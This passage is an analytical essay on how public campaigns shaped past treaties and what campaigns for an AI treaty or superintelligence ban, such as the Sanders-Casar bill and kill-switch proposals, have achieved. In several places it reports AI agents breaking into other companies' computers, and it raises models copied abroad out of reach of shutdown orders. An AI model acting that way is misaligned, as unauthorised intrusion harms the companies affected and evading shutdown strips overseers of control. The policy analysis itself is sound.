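Campaigners gave these governments expertise and prestige that they lacked. People who cleared mines or treated survivors knew more about the effects of mines than most diplomats did, and a small country could gain credit by taking the lead. Campaigners also pressured reluctant governments by naming them publicly. Princess Diana's visit to an Angolan minefield in January 1997 brought a great deal of publicity, and the campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

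Supporters of the ban also often repeated a doubtful estimate, that 110 million mines lay in the ground worldwide. In 1998 the US State Department cut its own estimate to between 60 and 70 million, and even that was largely guesswork. But the supporters' main point, that mines kept killing civilians long after wars ended, was true.

The campaign was also lucky. The Cold War was over, and most of the countries that signed did not depend on mines for their defence. Britain supported a full ban only after Labour won the May 1997 election, although the campaign had helped make the ban a popular promise. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. When Russia's war in Ukraine made mines seem useful again, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty, with the last withdrawal taking effect in February 2026.

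Supporters of a treaty need many governments to join, while opponents may only need to persuade one parliament to reject it. This favours recruiting willing governments over frightening unwilling ones. The landmine ban did some good even with partial membership, because each country that gave up its mines made some civilians safer. A cap on AI training could not start with partial membership if the United States and China were missing, though a coalition led by Canada and Austria could set an example or draft the rules.

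### What gives a campaign its force

Few people will protest over the wording of an enforcement clause, so campaigners asked simpler questions about who should be in charge. Estrada asked whether parents or a UN committee should make decisions about disabled children, and Freedom Party politicians asked whether Austria should serve Austrians or "globalists". People can answer these questions without reading the treaty, so correcting a claim about the legal text may not address their objection. For example, telling a mother that the UN committee can only make recommendations doesn't explain why it should comment on her child at all.

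An AI agreement that sent foreign inspectors into American data centres would raise the same question about who is in charge. Its supporters would find it harder to answer than the disability convention's supporters did, because the inspectors would have real powers.

The timing of a campaign also affects what it can change. The campaigns against ACTA and the migration compact became large only after negotiators had finished the text. By then, a government can't easily rewrite a clause without reopening the talks, so legislators and ministers have to accept or refuse the text. The WHO's critics organised while governments were still negotiating, so negotiators could respond by adding reassurances. This is a good reason to show people drafts early, even though doing so gives opponents more time.

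Early drafts are risky because people keep quoting clauses after negotiators have removed them, as happened with ACTA and the health regulations. If one government proposed letting inspectors copy a company's model, opponents might still be quoting the proposal years after the other governments had rejected it. Negotiators could limit the damage by publishing a list of what they dropped and when.

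A campaign also benefits when nobody rebuts its claims. ACTA's negotiators left their critics unanswered by meeting in secret. The migration compact's text was public, but Guhl found no visible rebuttals in the German online discussion until November, after Austria had left. He recommends answering false claims before people have heard them for months. The advice is sensible, but nobody knows whether an earlier answer would have kept Austria in. False claims about the understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI would be hard to rebut at any time, because there is no published text to quote.

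The number of people a campaign must influence depends on the approval rule. Opponents of the disability convention needed only 34 of the 99 senators who voted, and Strache's party could put pressure on one chancellor. In the General Assembly, 17 governments voted against the migration compact or abstained, and it passed anyway. An AI treaty in the US Senate would be vulnerable in the same way as the disability convention was, and an agreement approved by Congress as ordinary law would be less so.

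### Campaigns that failed

More than 3 million people signed a petition against the EU's trade agreement with Canada and a planned agreement with the United States, more than signed the one against ACTA. Large crowds also marched in Germany. The European Parliament still approved the Canadian agreement in February 2017, by 408 votes to 254.

The size of a petition doesn't reliably predict whether it will succeed. The EU's trade agreement with Canada offered exporters lower tariffs from the start, while ACTA's supporters had said it would change nothing in European law, so members of the European Parliament had little reason to defend it. An agreement under which companies are only asked to report AI incidents could be just as hard to defend if governments promote it as changing nothing.

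The protesters did win a concession. Before the vote, the EU and Canada replaced private arbitration between investors and governments with a permanent court, partly to satisfy critics. A list of only the treaties that campaigns defeated would omit both the protesters' failure to stop this one and the concession they won.

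## What have campaigns for an AI treaty achieved so far?

Campaigners for limits on frontier AI have collected tens of thousands of signatures and recruited more than 150 legislators in Britain and Canada. A bill to ban superintelligence has also been before the US Congress since September 2026. But no government has accepted the binding limits campaigners want. American politicians became much more interested in the subject that autumn, but only after AI agents had broken into other companies' computers and company heads had given warnings, so it is hard to say how much the campaigns contributed.

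### Who is campaigning, and for what

| Campaign | What it asks for | Whom it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition until development is safe and the public supports it | Governments and the public |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | An international agreement on forbidden uses and behaviours by the end of 2026 | Governments at the United Nations |
| ControlAI | A worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, with binding national rules on the way | Legislators |
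| PauseAI | An international pause on training the most capable models | Companies, governments and the public |
| Irreplaceable | A halt to all frontier AI development | American voters and Congress |

More than 15,000 people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence by 22 October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon put the number above 50,000 and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the statement's page showed more than 71,000 signatures.

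In an earlier letter, published in March 2023, the institute asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. The institute is well funded. In 2021 it received a gift of cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million, several times what either side's main election committee raised for the 2026 midterms.

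Three research and policy groups launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The call left governments to decide what the red lines should be, which made it easier to sign but harder to hold anyone to. In early December 2026, less than a month before the call's deadline for an international agreement on red lines, governments had not reached one. The closest thing to a new red line was an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on human involvement in military decisions, which has no published text.

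ControlAI's staff brief legislators in person. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada were warning of extinction and calling for "binding limits, up to a ban". That is fewer than one in ten members of the two parliaments, and they did not all ask for a ban. The statement ControlAI offered British legislators in 2025 urged the government to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By the end of 2025, ministers had not introduced a bill.

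PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and relies mostly on volunteers. Its protests have usually been small. About 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 to complain that Google had released a model without the safety information it had promised at the Seoul summit. Two months later, PauseAI's British branch published a letter from 60 British parliamentarians making the same complaint. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The letter put some political pressure on Google over an international promise that had no legal force.

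Irreplaceable is newer and entirely American. In August 2026 the group asked for "a slowdown" on its website, but by the autumn it was organising its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* on 20 October. In the week of 30 November it launched a campaign costing at least $1 million, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable does not expect Congress to act until 2029, with binding rules in place by January 2030. The plan mentions federal legislation but no treaty.

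These campaigns can't take credit for the European Union's ratification of the Framework Convention in May 2026. Governments began negotiating that treaty before most of the groups existed, and it does little to restrict frontier development.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026. He introduced it on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a House version the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written safety rules.

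"Advanced" would mean any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the department's head would adjust every year. The initial threshold is ten times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty but below outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, so the pause would stop the main work of every frontier company. Companies also could not modify or fine-tune covered models during the pause. Read literally, this rule could prevent a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault.

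Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that broke the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Penalties like these make the definition of superintelligence important, but accounts of it differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk quotes a summary of the bill that also includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026).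 Under the broader definition, prosecutors could argue that a product already on sale was illegal.

The Sanders-Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Passing it would not force a president to negotiate. The bill's domestic provisions might do more for a treaty. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that AI companies would have to give the new department full access to their computer systems and data centres. A country that already inspects its own data centres would find it easier to show a treaty partner that it was complying.

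The pause would start in the United States without waiting for China. Casar argued in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* that acting first would show Beijing that Washington was serious about a deal, and that an American pause would slow China too because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. The second argument is plausible, but Chinese companies could keep learning from American models already on sale, and they would still have their own researchers and chips.

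Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected any moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Polls suggest that many voters share this worry. A bill would address it if the pause began only when China accepted an equivalent one, but China could then decide whether American companies ever had to stop.

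Ten days before Xi arrived in Washington, Sanders urged Trump to negotiate an AI treaty with him, saying that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had shown that rivals could reach such an agreement. The visit produced a dialogue and an incident channel, but no treaty. These results are weak evidence of Sanders's influence, because the press had already reported plans for the dialogue in July.

### The emergency button

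A much milder bill also stalled. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The act would require developers to build a way to shut down any advanced model they sold in the United States. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it.

Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He worried that the requirement would cover ordinary software, such as programs that check prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence first. Kennedy refused, saying another study would only cause delay. Senators never voted on the bill, despite headlines saying the Senate had blocked it, so the episode doesn't show how many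 would support it.

A bipartisan House bill from July would go further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would do little against a model already copied to computers abroad, so a shutdown rule would eventually need international cooperation as well.

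### After the election

The Democrats' victory in November improved the prospects of AI legislation in general more than those of a ban. Wilkins thought it unclear whether moderate Democrats would support one. In *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026), Sanders said he still wanted to ban superintelligence and would introduce several AI bills in 2027. In early December he said on the Senate floor that AI development should be treated as a national emergency. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so he and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs after 3 January, as will the sponsors of the two shutdown bills.

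AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes no plans for a treaty. It reports that Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate majority, named protection from rising electricity costs as a priority, and that Representative Lori Trahan plans bills on independent testing and on companies' liability for harm.

Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Passing the Sanders bill against Trump's wishes would be harder than approving a treaty he had signed, which needs only the 67 senators. Democrats could instead attach a smaller measure to a spending or defence bill that Trump does not want to veto, but they could hardly attach a pause on the whole frontier industry. Sanders hopes to persuade him, and told McQue that Trump "changes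 his mind every day".

### Did the campaigns cause the surge?

Sanders mostly gave other reasons for his bill. When he announced it, he cited the OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's computers, Dario Amodei's description of AI systems as hard to control, and the July letter from AI company employees. MeriTalk reports that his office also mentioned similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The 17 Democratic senators who asked Trump to negotiate with China cited recent incidents too.

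Politicians can cite a recent event to support a position they already held, or one that somebody else had prepared for them. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that advocates often work out a policy years in advance, then wait for a crisis that makes politicians want it. A break-in by AI agents most naturally leads to demands for better security, incident reports or an off switch. A permanent ban on superintelligence follows less directly, and campaigners had been asking for a prohibition since at least the previous October.

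The Future of Life Institute also hosted Sanders, who promoted the coming bill on 15 September at its Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting of nearly 300 people in Washington. But his ban is permanent, while the institute's statement would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public accepted it, so if campaigners gave him the idea, he changed it. Correspondence or early drafts of the bill could show who suggested what.

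ControlAI's briefings could provide a better test, since news of the incidents reached legislators whether or not anyone had briefed them. These figures are invented:

| | Supported a ban in June | Supported a ban in October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 legislators whom campaigners had briefed | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| 100 similar legislators whom they had not | 5 | 25 | +20 |

If briefed and unbriefed legislators would otherwise have reacted to the news in the same way, the incidents account for a rise of 20 and the briefings for the other 10. But campaigners probably get meetings with legislators who are already interested, and who may react more strongly to bad news anyway. ControlAI could address this by choosing at random whom to approach first. The comparison could also understate the campaign's effect, because briefed legislators talk to their colleagues. No such comparison seems to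 have been published.

Comparing countries would also help show whether campaigns matter. The same incidents made news everywhere, so if campaigns matter, legislators should have moved further in Britain and Canada, where campaigners briefed them, than in similar countries where nobody did. It would also suggest that campaigns matter if legislators stayed interested through a year without incidents.

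Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, expect a disaster to matter more than any campaign. They told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that they foresee an AI incident that kills people, after which Trump and Xi would deal with each other directly. Jeremie Harris called a treaty "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, but Congress could instead approve an agreement by ordinary law. If the Harrises are right about the disaster, campaigners can help beforehand by getting governments to build the verification tools that Trump and Xi would need, which Harris said do not yet exist.

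### A ban or smaller steps?

Supporters of a treaty disagree about how much to ask for. Miotti wants a complete international prohibition. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI vastly smarter than humans, so testing models before release and restricting chip exports cannot be enough. He also thinks time is short because, within a few years, superintelligence may need so little hardware that inspectors could not find it.

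Miotti answers doubts about feasibility by comparing his proposal with nuclear non-proliferation, but the comparison is less encouraging than he suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and four others have built their own. A superintelligence that escaped control could be catastrophic even if only one country built it.

In Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, the journalist Garrison Lovely explains that his main recommendation used to be a "pause button", meaning the tools to slow AI if necessary. He came to think that its main attraction was that nobody could object to it. He now wants people to organise to stop companies from replacing human workers altogether, which goes well beyond preventing a loss of control.

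The employees' letter is the best example of what a smaller demand can gain. The blogger thezvi credits its success to careful wording. The letter avoided the words "pause" and "extinction", and employees could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By contrast, only a few employees have publicly supported the Sanders bill. However, thezvi noticed that many opponents ignored the distinction between pacing and pausing. Moderate wording wins over fewer people if the public hears about a proposal mainly from critics who call it a shutdown.

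Small steps might lead to larger ones. The Montreal Protocol grew stricter in this way, and outside audits of AI companies would give inspectors skills that a stricter agreement needs. But governments had time to tighten the Protocol. If dangerous systems are only a year or two away, there may not be time for a series of small steps. Small steps could also make politicians feel they have done enough, as voluntary programmes did in experiments on environmental policy. Whether to start small therefore depends largely on how soon the danger comes and on whether the first law makes the second easier to pass.

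The nuclear freeze campaign is the main historical example supporting a big, simple demand. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought that technical campaigns against single weapons, or demands that only one side disarm, put people off. In The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, Lovely writes that 59 per cent of voters in three Massachusetts districts backed the freeze, although the districts also voted for Reagan. About a million people marched for it in New York in 1982.

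The nuclear freeze movement did not win a freeze. The House passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, the Senate rejected one, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported the idea. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty that abolished one class of missile. Historians disagree about how far the movement pushed him towards it, and many conservatives credit his military build-up instead.

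Critics in the 1980s also said that a nuclear freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. An AI freeze would lock in an American one, so China would be the country to object. Forsberg's plan had one advantage over the Sanders bill with American voters, because the United States and the Soviet Union would have stopped together.

Evidence from message testing is thin. The AI Policy Institute found that voters prefer safety standards to a temporary ban. This suggests that modest demands win broader approval, but it doesn't show which message would get people to march or phone a senator. A better experiment would randomly assign people to see messages about audits, a mutual pause or a permanent ban, and then count how many in each group contacted their legislators.

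Some campaigners hope that demanding a ban will at least make audits look reasonable by comparison. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested a similar idea using animal-rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect, so demanding a ban may do little to help campaigners who ask only for audits.

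### Could the issue come to belong to one party?

A treaty cannot pass the new Senate without Republican votes, so campaigners have a strong reason to keep the issue from becoming a Democratic cause. The known sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence come from the left of Congress. Irreplaceable listed 18 partners for its walkout, including the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. None of the 18 is a well-known conservative group. Irreplaceable also collects donations through ActBlue, a platform for Democratic and progressive causes. The nuclear freeze campaign also began on the left, but its organisers later recruited Catholic bishops, retired admirals and people who wanted to balance the budget.

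Politicians on both sides have begun to make AI risk partisan. Trump wrote in September that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change, which he called a hoax. That evening Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator seeking re-election in Georgia, called for AI executives to testify before Congress and for inspectors to visit their laboratories. He also called Trump "compromised" because Trump's eldest son's investment firm had put money into AI companies, according to The Daily Beast's *Rising Dem Star Gives Damning One-Word Verdict on Trump*. A Republican who hears the case for inspections mainly as an attack on Trump has a new reason to oppose them, though voters may well want to know about the investments.

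American opinion on climate change shows how widely political parties can divide over an issue. In 1997, Gallup found that just under half of both Republicans and Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

The Future of Life Institute has tried to avoid this split. Speakers listed for its September assembly included the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Steve Bannon and the heads of two large labour organisations, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). The speakers agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Sanders used his speech to call for a treaty with Xi, and Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories. A coalition like this could pass rules for American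 companies but might break up over an agreement with China.

Some Republicans in Congress are open to an agreement, though. In one of the closest House races of 2026, the Democratic challenger in Michigan, William Lawrence, called for a moratorium on advanced models and talks on an international treaty. The Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, did not attack the idea. His spokesman said in WKAR's *Lawrence calls for pause on advanced AI development, federal jobs program* (2026) that Barrett was himself exploring "international treaty agreements" to keep advanced AI from becoming a threat.
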